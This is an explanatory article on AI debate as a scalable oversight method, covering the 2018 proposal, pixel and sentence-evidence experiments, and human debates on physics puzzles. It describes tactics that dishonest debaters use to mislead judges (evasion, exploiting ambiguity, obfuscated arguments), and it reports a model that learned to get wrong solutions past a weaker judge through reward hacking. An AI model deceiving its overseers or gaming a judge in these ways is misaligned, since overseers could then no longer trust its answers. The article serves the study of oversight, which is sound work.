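# The first experiments on AI debate as an oversight method, and why they needed debaters able to argue

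## How debate is meant to help a weaker judge

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who could not have settled the question alone decides which made the better case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. It is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. "Debate" also names an unrelated technique in which several models discuss a problem as equals and then vote on the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish the two methods in *Debate Helps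 Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, since the voting technique has no judge.

### The supervision problem and the game

Developers shape the behavior of AI systems largely through human feedback. For a simple task, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, a person can demonstrate what to do. For a harder one, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, people can't demonstrate the movement but can say which of two attempts looks better. Irving and colleagues were concerned with still harder tasks, where a person cannot tell whether a finished answer is right. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn that if the raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, this method trains the model to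 sound truthful, whether or not it is.

An obvious remedy is to train a second system to point out flaws in the first one's answers. But an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, in ways that are just as hard to see, and so may the reply to it. The 2018 proposal follows this chain to its end and lets two systems attack each other's arguments until a person has enough information to decide. The game has five steps:

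1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater's reward is its chance of winning, so that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss (a zero-sum game).

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The debaters' reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so the method works only if true answers tend to win. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying in such a contest is harder than refuting a lie. They do not present this as a theorem, and they describe the question of whether it holds in any particular setting as empirical.

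If the claim holds, the researchers hope the game will settle into an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, and that both debaters will then try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training methods can find something close to this equilibrium, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without the safeguard. Capability matters because few people would use a safe method that produced much weaker systems.

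In the original game the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, so no one has to lie. Most experiments instead assign the correct answer to one debater, the honest one, and an incorrect answer to the other, the dishonest one. Irving and colleagues did the same in their own tests, reasoning that if the honest side beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play optimally would become honest.

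### Eight primes or nine

The 2018 paper illustrates the game with a protocol for counting prime numbers. In a small case, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 20. Alice says nine, and Bob correctly says eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The judge can add and can test one number for primality, but has no time to test all twenty.

Alice has to split the claim into two halves and give a count for each. The two counts must add up to nine, so at least one is wrong, and Bob has to say which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and so on.

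| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True counts | Bob points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 4 in 1–10, 5 in 11–20 | 4 and 4 | 11–20 |
| 11–20 | 5 | 3 in 11–15, 2 in 16–20 | 2 and 2 | 11–15 |
| 11–15 | 3 | 2 in 11–13, 1 in 14–15 | 2 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | none at 14, 1 at 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four rounds Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but she had to put it somewhere. If she had given the correct count of eight at the start and split it truthfully, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

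The judge checked four small sums and one number. This workload grows slowly because every round halves the range. Counting the primes up to a million takes about twenty rounds, and up to a billion about thirty. The debaters need to know the counts for enormous ranges, but the judge still only adds pairs of numbers and tests a single one at the end.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they require, generalizes this pattern. In this account, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one system can give it a solution to check, it can also answer those in NP, the class of questions whose solutions can be verified quickly. If a second system can object, the judge can answer questions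 of the form "is there a claim that survives every objection?", and each further round adds another layer of claim or objection. Irving and colleagues show that when the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns is in this class. The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

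The assumption about the debaters is demanding, since an honest debater might need an exponentially long computation just to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of human judgments stays constant however long the underlying computation is. The protocols require the debating models to be able to write out reasoning that a careful person could in principle have checked step by step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of transcript bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Both results reduce the judge's work, and the 2023 one also reduces the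 computation an honest debater needs, but that debater must still find the winning moves.

### What the debaters must be able to do

In the prime game, the honest debater can lose by challenging the wrong range. Suppose Bob had pointed to 1–10 in the first round. Alice's count of four primes in that range is correct, so Alice could have defended it truthfully to the end, and the judge would have accepted the total of nine. Bob would have lost despite having the right answer, because winning also required finding where Alice's count was wrong.

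Debaters arguing in ordinary language must also answer each other's objections and stand by their earlier claims. In an example from the 2018 paper, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Bob's reply counts because it addresses the passport problem, which a remark about Bali's beaches would not have done. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii once Bali looks better than Alaska, because under optimal play a debater who changes arguments concedes. The prime game needs the same rule, because if Alice could revise an earlier count whenever the halves failed to add up, Bob could never locate the error.

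The vacation example also shows why the judge's confidence is a poor signal for when to stop. A judge might have been sure of Bali after the opening answers, then sure of Alaska after the passport objection. In the proposal, the debate ends when one debater predicts that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, so the debaters must be able to predict how a judge will react. The debaters should also be evenly matched. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. Their remedy is self-play, training in which a model competes against a copy of itself.

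A debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case and may leave the other points unanswered, which makes the honest side's work easier than it would be in a debating society. Without this rule, a short exchange could not stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. The paper acknowledges that human judges may find the rule unnatural, and may go on believing a moving argument after another argument made alongside it is shown to be misleading.

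No AI system of 2018 could play this game in English. Irving and colleagues wrote that open-ended dialogue models were still far from human performance and that even evaluating them was difficult. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that announced the proposal, called the language modeling of the day "insufficient for this task." In February 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay by Irving and Amanda Askell, still placed real debates in natural language "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems." The 2018 paper therefore tested machine debaters that could only reveal pixels of a handwritten digit, and the 2019 essay proposed using people as debaters until models could debate in natural language.

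### How an experiment measures success

Debate is meant for questions that nobody can check, but an experiment on such questions would be useless because the experimenters could not tell a good verdict from a bad one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* therefore recommends starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. It also says that the wrong answer must be plausible, or the honest debater would win for uninteresting reasons. The debaters must know more than the judge, who could otherwise just answer directly. The length limit must be too short for a full proof. Finally, the judge must be able to check some facts. For example, two debaters who have seen a coin land cannot usefully argue about the result before a judge who will never see the coin.

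The hardest of these conditions to arrange is the gap between debater and judge. In the long run, the gap that matters is in ability, but in 2018 machines outperformed people at few tasks. Irving and colleagues suggested substituting a gap in knowledge, by showing the debaters something the judge cannot see.

Most later experiments put this into practice with *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of reading questions originally built to test how well models understand long documents. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 stories and articles, which average roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The question writers read each text in full before writing questions. Two groups of readers then answered them. One group had unlimited time. The other had about 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for a phrase, then five seconds to choose an answer. Questions that most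 of the hurried readers got wrong went into a harder subset, which makes up half of the collection. The majority answer of three readers without a time limit was right on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

In the hidden-text design, only the debaters can read the story. Michael and colleagues reduced each question's four answer options to two, the correct answer and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting. They used mainly science fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, so that general knowledge would help little. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as verbatim. The judge can check these quotations, but anything else a debater says may be false.

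The hidden-text design is convenient, but the gap it creates between debaters and judge is one of information. A judge may do better after such a debate only because they saw the relevant sentences. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage of debate weakens when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make the related criticism that future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as in what they have read. A result from the hidden-text design therefore applies only partly to an ability gap, where both sides see the same material but the judge is less able to make sense of it.

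A judge's accuracy means little without a baseline. The baseline here is the accuracy of an unaided judge, who sees only the question and the two answers. It varies between experiments and can differ from the 50% expected by chance. On the hard QuALITY questions, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found 48% for language models and 60% for people. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports 67% for a model on the AI company's own selection of QuALITY questions. Unaided judges may beat chance because the wording of an answer gives something away or, for models, because the story was in the training data. Judges can also start out below chance. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for an answer before and after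 the debate. Their human judges were right only 41.3% of the time beforehand, so a final score of 50% would have been an improvement.

The ceiling is the accuracy of a judge who has all the information the debaters have. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a language model that could read the story scored 92.5%. The gap between floor and ceiling is how much debate could improve the judge's accuracy, and reaching the ceiling would mean the debaters had conveyed everything the judge needed.

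Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a comparison for debate, to find out what the second debater contributes. The judge talks to a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half of the time and the wrong answer the other half. To keep the comparison fair, the adviser may write twice as much per turn as a debater. They describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also questions one unreliable expert with no opponent to object.

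Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the experimenters make half of the advice wrong, so a judge who believes everything the adviser says will score exactly 50%, however much the adviser knows. They say that strong evidence for debate would be a score significantly above that of the unaided judge. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would itself give. The same credulous judge then scores as well as the adviser, so if the adviser is right 80% of the time, the judge is too. A study that finds debate ahead of ordinary consultancy shows that an opponent helps against an adviser who is often made to mislead. It doesn't show that the judge does better than with no help, or than with a capable adviser who picks its own side.

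### Debate as training and debate as a way to answer

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards, which over many debates are supposed to train the model to answer honestly. After training, the model can give its answer, the second step of the game, and stop there. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an attempt at such training, says many readers with a technical interest in AI safety have missed this and think of debate as something to run whenever a question comes up.

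Debate can serve that second purpose too. Two models argue over a particular question, and the user takes the judge's verdict as the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an arrangement that falls between the two purposes, in which human judges take part only during training. Afterward the models still debate, and the user trusts the first model's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

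How much an experiment can prove depends partly on whether its debaters were trained to debate or only instructed to. Instructing an existing model to argue a side is much easier than training it on thousands of verdicts, and most studies with language models have done only that. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used untrained debaters, note that the theory offers guarantees only for debaters that have finished training with the judge, and they treat their own as a proxy. This can make debate look better than it is because, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* observes, honesty might win among debaters picked at random, while more practiced ones would have learned to lie successfully.

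An experiment with untrained debaters can also miss a benefit of debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker model acting as judge. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the variant of RLHF in which a model does the rating, and reward hacking means exploiting the rater's errors for a higher score. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to get wrong solutions past the judge, but the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when the model had one. This difference emerged during training, so an experiment with untrained debaters could not have found it.

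## Machine debaters that could only point at evidence

No model in 2018 could answer an objection in English, but debaters don't need language to show the judge evidence that is certain to be genuine. Irving and colleagues also needed such evidence for questions with too much material to show a person. One of their examples is whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation, a theory about the early universe. The debaters would reveal small regions of the picture, and the method would fail if they could forge them. The researchers had machines play the most extreme version of this game, in which a debater reveals a single pixel per turn.

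### A digit seen through six pixels

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in light strokes on a black background. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had four or six. The judge saw the position and brightness of each revealed pixel. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose pixels that misled the judge.

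The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to identify digits from four or six non-black pixels picked at random. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. They froze it before the games because training it during them would have required the right answers, which nobody has in the situations debate is meant for. The drawback was that the frozen judge treated every pixel as randomly picked, even though a debater trying to win had chosen each one.

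The debaters had no training. A program chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of a game and focuses mostly on the promising ones. It ran 10,000 playouts before each move and used the judge's network to score the pixels at the end of each one, so the debaters did not need their own model of what a 5 looks like. With direct access to the judge and a short list of legal moves, they could come close to the optimal play that the theory of debate assumes.

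Irving and colleagues describe a game in which the image is a 5 and the dishonest debater claims it is a 6. The dishonest debater reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater then reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have nothing, and the judge decides on 5.

The honest debater won most games, but its margin depended on who moved first and on whether the dishonest debater had to name its false digit at the start:

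| Pixels | First to move | Honest wins, no false digit named | Honest wins, false digit named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Dishonest | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Dishonest | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The 2018 paper reports this as an increase in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The two figures in each pair come from somewhat different tasks. With random pixels, the judge had to pick one digit out of ten, while in the games with a named lie it only compared the scores of the two claimed digits. That is easier, although the researchers partly made up for it by playing a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counting the image as a loss if any of them worked. The games without a named lie kept the ten-way choice,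 so they allow a more direct comparison. In those games, debate raised accuracy by 15.0 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Random pixels are also a modest baseline, and the experiment did not test a single adviser choosing all the pixels.

### Naming the lie in advance

If the dishonest debater did not have to name a false digit in advance, it won whenever the judge guessed any wrong digit. It could begin by revealing pixels that suggested a 6 and, once the honest debater had revealed the top right corner, switch to a digit with a stroke there, such as a 9. The honest debater had to rule out nine wrong digits with two or three pixels. When the dishonest debater had to name its digit first, the honest debater could use all of its pixels to distinguish that digit from the true one.

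This is the same rule that stops Alice from switching to Hawaii in the vacation example. Irving and colleagues attribute its effect to a short debate then having fewer arguments to cover. In the digit game, making the dishonest debater name its lie gained the honest side 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four, even though the dishonest debater could pick whichever lie worked best.

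Picking the best of nine lies also gave the dishonest side an advantage unrelated to the evidence. Tree search is partly random, so one of nine attempts might succeed by luck. To reduce this effect, the researchers averaged three runs of each lie. With only one run per lie, the honest debater won 87.7% of the time with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

When the dishonest debater fooled the judge, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. When the judge was given random pixels instead, its mistakes followed no obvious pattern. Irving and colleagues think the lies probably worked because the rules let debaters reveal only light pixels. An 8 has strokes almost everywhere that a 5 does, so the best proof that a digit is not an 8 would be a black spot where an 8 has a stroke, and the honest debater was not allowed to show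 one.

### When true facts are enough

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) describe feature debate, a mathematical model inspired by the digit game. The world is a list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater may reveal N facts, all true. The judge knows the prior probability of each possible world and updates correctly on every fact, but does not account for the debaters having selected the facts, much like the judge in the digit game. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

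If the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate reaches the true answer, because the honest debater can reveal all of them without help. But with even one more relevant fact, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for this form of debate.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a claim is true only if six independent conditions all hold, each with a 50% chance of holding, and each debater may reveal three facts. All six hold, but the honest debater can reveal only three of them, and the dishonest debater uses its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge then thinks there is a one in eight chance that the other three conditions hold, and sides with the false answer. The dishonest debater wins without saying anything untrue or revealing anything that supports its case.

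For other questions, the answer depends on whether the number of true conditions is odd or even, so any condition still hidden can reverse it. A judge who expects hidden conditions to be false will be confident after each new fact, but will change sides whenever another condition is revealed to be true.

In the last kind, a dishonest debater distracts by revealing an unlikely problem, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix, as Bob did with the expedited passport. If explaining the problem away takes several facts, the dishonest debater can use up the honest side's turns while spending few of its own.

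Facts that bear on the answer independently, like the pros and cons of a car, are easier to analyze. Their effects on the judge add up (in the logarithm of the odds), so each debater plays its N strongest facts and the order of play makes no difference. This comes close to the intuition behind the digit game, that an image is more likely to contain pixels that prove the truth than pixels that prove a lie. But the intuition could fail, because a false answer supported by a few striking facts can beat a true one supported by many weak ones.

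The second player does better in the digit game. Irving and colleagues argue that if the first player had a winning strategy, the second could adopt it by ignoring the opponent's last move. The second player also reveals the final pixel, so the opponent cannot respond to it. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the smallest possible error grows as the result depends more on who speaks last, so they suggest reversing the order as a simple test of whether a debate is tracking the truth. In the digit game without a named lie, moving second gained the honest debater 17.4 points with four pixels and 14.1 with six. With a named lie, the gain was about three points in both cases, so by this test too, commitment made the game more reliable.

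### True sentences for false answers

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) tested whether selected sentences, which carry far more meaning than pixels, would also favor the truth. They used two sets of English exams for Chinese students: RACE, which has written passages and four answers per question, and DREAM, which has dialogues and three answers per question. Teachers had written the wrong answers to be plausible. The judge was a model trained to answer such questions, and the researchers assigned each possible answer to an "evidence agent" that could only quote sentences from the passage.

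The agents followed a simple rule. If an agent for answer *i* has already chosen the sentences *E*, it adds the sentence *s* that maximizes

p(*i* | *E* ∪ {*s*}, *Q*, *A*)

where p is the probability the judge gives to answer *i* after reading only those sentences, the question *Q* and the answer options *A*. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge. Others were versions of BERT, a language model that could classify text but not write arguments, and learned to predict how the judge would react. This training needed no answer key, only the judge's reactions.

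The researchers then had people act as the judge on 100 questions from each exam. For each question, people saw one sentence, chosen to support one of the answers, and picked an answer without reading the passage. The table shows how often they picked the answer the sentence was meant to support. The agent in the table was trained to predict the judge's probability.

| Sentence shown | RACE, answer right | RACE, answer wrong | DREAM, answer right | DREAM, answer wrong |
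|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| Chosen by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| Chosen by the agent | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |

On RACE, people chose the agent's answer more than twice as often when it was right. But they favored the right answers even before they saw any evidence, probably because the wording hinted at them. The agent's sentence helped wrong answers almost as much as right ones. It added 22.1 points to a right answer and 15.3 to a wrong one, which nearly doubled the wrong answer's share. The difference was larger on DREAM, where the sentence added 34.0 points to right answers and 7.9 to wrong ones. Sentences chosen by people also supported wrong answers.

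In one RACE passage, true sentences could lead people to wrong answers. According to the passage, carelessness causes many big fires, a lighted cigarette thrown from a car can start one, and a fire can sometimes start on its own. The question asks what causes many big fires, and the wrong answers are cigarettes, dry grass and fires that start by themselves. For each of the four answers, an agent found a sentence that led people to choose it. When people read all four sentences together, they correctly chose carelessness.

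Competition helped more generally. Perez and colleagues showed people one sentence from each agent, so they read about three sentences instead of eighteen. With the best agents, people's accuracy on RACE reached 73.2%, compared with 52.5% for people who saw no text and 82.3% for those who read the whole passage. But much of this gain came from picking relevant text. People reached 69.7% when a program picked the sentences most similar to the question, without arguing for any answer. The agents also chose their sentences simultaneously, so none responded to another.

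Some agents convinced the model judge with sentences that did not support their answers, as the agents for two wrong answers did with a passage about a Chinese tower. Search agents, which tried every sentence on the judge, were particularly good at finding such quirks in it. On RACE, people chose a search agent's answer less often than the learned agent's (38.4% against 42.0%, counting right and wrong answers together), though both had targeted the same judge. Perez and colleagues suggest that learned agents, which only predict the judge's reactions, have trouble finding sentences that exploit its quirks.

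### What evidence cannot do without claims

Both experiments could test whether true evidence favors true answers when each side picks the evidence that suits it. For digits it usually did, especially when the lying debater had to commit to a specific wrong digit. For exam passages the advantage was smaller and varied between the two exams. Neither experiment could test the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because no debater could say anything false or rebut anything. An honest debater able to argue in its own words could have pointed out that throwing a lighted cigarette from a car is an example of carelessness. The debater in the experiment could only show the judge another sentence from the passage and leave the judge to see the connection.

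Debaters can also dispute what a piece of evidence means. Kovařík and Carey imagine two debaters who disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat. One says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. Each statement commits the debater to further claims about the picture, and eventually one debater will contradict itself or make a claim that a single pixel can settle. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims and commitments critical to debate's success, but their model of pure evidence leaves them out.

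Letting debaters make claims would also allow the honest debater to win in the example of the six conditions. If the dishonest debater had to say which condition fails, the honest one could refute that claim by revealing the condition. *Debate is efficient with your time* generalizes this move and calls it cross-examination. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, truthfully or not, and the other points to a step that does not follow. Combining 1,025 conditions two at a time takes 1,024 steps. The judge reads ten bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. A debater who could only reveal facts would have to show the judge all 1,025 conditions.

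Later debates between language models combined free argument with quotations that software had verified. Irving and colleagues had already built a version of the pixel game for people. The debaters could say anything about a picture but reveal only one pixel each.

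## Human debaters in place of machines

In the human version of the pixel game, debaters argued about pictures of cats and dogs and could draw rectangles on a blank frame to show the judge which part of a picture they meant. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* presents this game as a prototype for experiments with human debaters. One of Irving and Askell's main uncertainties was how well people would judge debates, and they could study that without any AI.

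In the essay's example, a dog stands in front of a brick wall. The honest debater marks its long, floppy ear. The dishonest debater marks part of the same ear and says it is the pointed ear of a cat. The honest debater replies that the cat's head would then have to be where the picture shows only bricks, and the dishonest debater says the cat is behind the bricks. This claim is specific enough to test in one small part of the picture, which would contain an edge if the animal were behind the wall. That part is all one color, so the dishonest debater gives up.

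Honest debaters won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell were cautious about drawing conclusions from this. A judge could ask each debater to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. Someone describing a real dog can do this easily, but someone inventing a cat will hesitate. An AI might invent details as fluently as it reports them, so a win of this kind would only reflect a human weakness. A fair test must therefore remove such "tells," which also include tone of voice and eye contact. It also needs practiced debaters and enough questions and people for statistical analysis. These requirements add to the earlier ones for known answers, plausible lies and checkable facts, and some of them conflict. For example, people who know a subject well enough to debate it may have had little practice at lying about it.

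Irving and Askell also tried a few debates between experts, with a layperson as judge. One was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, which roughly means whether ordinary algorithms can quickly solve every problem that algorithms that flip coins can. The debaters could quote short definitions from Wikipedia, but not from any page that answered the question. The plan was to show other judges only the finished transcript, to hide signs of who was lying, so the debaters had little contact with the layperson in the room. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the lying debater. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding, though it would have been easy to do.

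In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any inputs make a logical circuit output "true." The dishonest debater described a supposedly fast algorithm. The honest debater asked for the exact operation the algorithm used, quoted a sentence saying that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1, and argued that they would not after one step. This judge and all later readers of the transcript identified the dishonest debater. Two debates on different topics can't show that the judge's questions made the difference, and Irving and Askell offer the transcript only as an illustration.

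### Physics puzzles and lay judges

Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving turned the idea into a research project at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, and Barnes and Christiano continued it in 2020. They tried several tasks, including questions about a text that only the debaters could read, before settling on problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The debaters knew much more physics than the judges, so their advantage came from understanding rather than from access to a text.

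The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

The early debates had almost no rules. Debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read either nothing or a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. But the workers rushed through the task, so the team switched to better judges who could also question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

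The researchers then dropped the statistical comparisons and aimed for an honest-side advantage clear enough for everyone involved to feel, which they could check much faster. They played debates mostly among themselves, looked at how the dishonest side had got away with its answer, changed the rules and played again. Outside judges had to pass a short test by answering all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and getting at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but still needed one to judge the physics.

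The debates between humans were a way to develop rules, and they produced no controlled estimate of how accurate the judges were. The questions, judges and rules kept changing, and the people who designed the rules also played under them. In 2021, Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work. The work is more useful as a record of how skilled people managed to defend false answers.

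### Evasion and control of the framing

In free-form debates, dishonest debaters could avoid the weak points of their arguments. One pretended not to understand a question, asked for clarification and added a new question to take control of the conversation. Others said an objection missed the point or claimed to have found a flaw in the honest side's case. The debaters often ended up repeating their most persuasive points, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

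A more attentive judge would not necessarily solve this. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson doesn't know which accusation to investigate. The debaters usually do know, so the team wrote rules that used their knowledge. Each debater breaks its case into several claims, and the opponent can object to any of them. One disputed claim then becomes the subject of the next round, where the debaters break it down again, as they do with number ranges in the prime-counting game. The judge decides the debate on the last round alone, which should concern a claim small enough for a layperson to understand.

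Someone has to choose which claim to pursue. If the rules picked a debater at random to choose, the dishonest one could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never end. The team therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can recover the lost points by leading the debate to it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument can keep losing points without ever reaching a mistake.

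A dishonest debater could also make a series of true claims that together suggested something false. Under the revised rules, the honest debater could dispute both the claims and whether they supported the answer.

A related problem arose when the dishonest debater spoke first and controlled the framing. If it broke a physics problem down in the wrong way, every statement it then made within that framework could be true, and the honest debater had to spend its turns attacking the framework instead of explaining the right answer. To address this, the team had both debaters present their answers and supporting claims at the same time, before seeing the other's, and then raise their objections at the same time. This meant the judge always had a constructive case from the honest side to compare with the dishonest one.

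### One iceberg, two meanings

Breaking arguments into small pieces made it easier to exploit ambiguity. In the prime-counting game, for example, a debater can defend the false claim that there are five primes up to 10 by saying that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each answer sounds fine by itself because "between" can include or exclude the endpoints, and the judge of the final round sees only one of the two answers.

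The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes, "the displacement due to the iceberg" increases, so water spills over the side. The phrase can mean two things:

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |
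| Only the ice | Yes, because the ice sinks lower | No, because the ice only takes up space that the air had filled |

The argument works only if one meaning has a "yes" in both columns, and neither does. But the dishonest debater could say it had meant only the ice if the honest debater disputed that the displacement increases, and the ice and the air together if the honest debater disputed that the water would spill. Statements in these debates were limited to about 250 characters, which left little room to explain the trick to someone who already found displacement confusing.

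The team's answer was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the system would save a copy of a debater whenever it made a statement, and the opponent could later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy would not know which part of the argument was now in dispute, so it couldn't choose the more convenient meaning. The honest debater would then attack the step from displacement to spilling if the copy answered "only the ice," or the claim that displacement increases if it answered "the ice and the air." If several copies contradicted one another or refused to answer, the honest debater could show that to the judge. Barnes told Filan that the idea came out of a conversation between Christiano and a colleague, Chelsea Voss. In the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends debate to problems beyond PSPACE.

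Researchers can't copy a person, so they devised two substitutes. Debaters could tell each other in advance how they would answer such questions, and return to an earlier point in the debate if an answer surprised them. Or a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement could answer in the debater's place. The first substitute relies on good faith, which a real dishonest debater would not have.

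The team found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but thought it might make training difficult. The rule rewards a debater for giving answers that match those of its own copies but that its opponent, another copy of the same model, can't predict. The researchers suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, whereas the people who proposed debate in 2018 had hoped that training would lead to one.

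### Errors that neither debater can find

All of these rules help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is, but an honest debater may not know. Barnes found this while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting out of pipes. The dishonest side used an argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because a simpler one about perpetual motion contradicted it, but could not say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater can build a long argument with an error that neither side can locate.

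They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test shows quickly that the number is not prime. Finding its factors is much harder, and the security of a widely used encryption system depends on this difficulty. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, and splits the claim in two:

1. It has no prime factor smaller than some number X.
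2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If it could always tell which range contained the smaller factor, it could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times, and so break the encryption. It can only guess, and if each guess has an even chance of being right, the chance that it is still following the error after 20 rounds is about one in a million. Bob could win the original prime-counting game only because he knew the count for every range.

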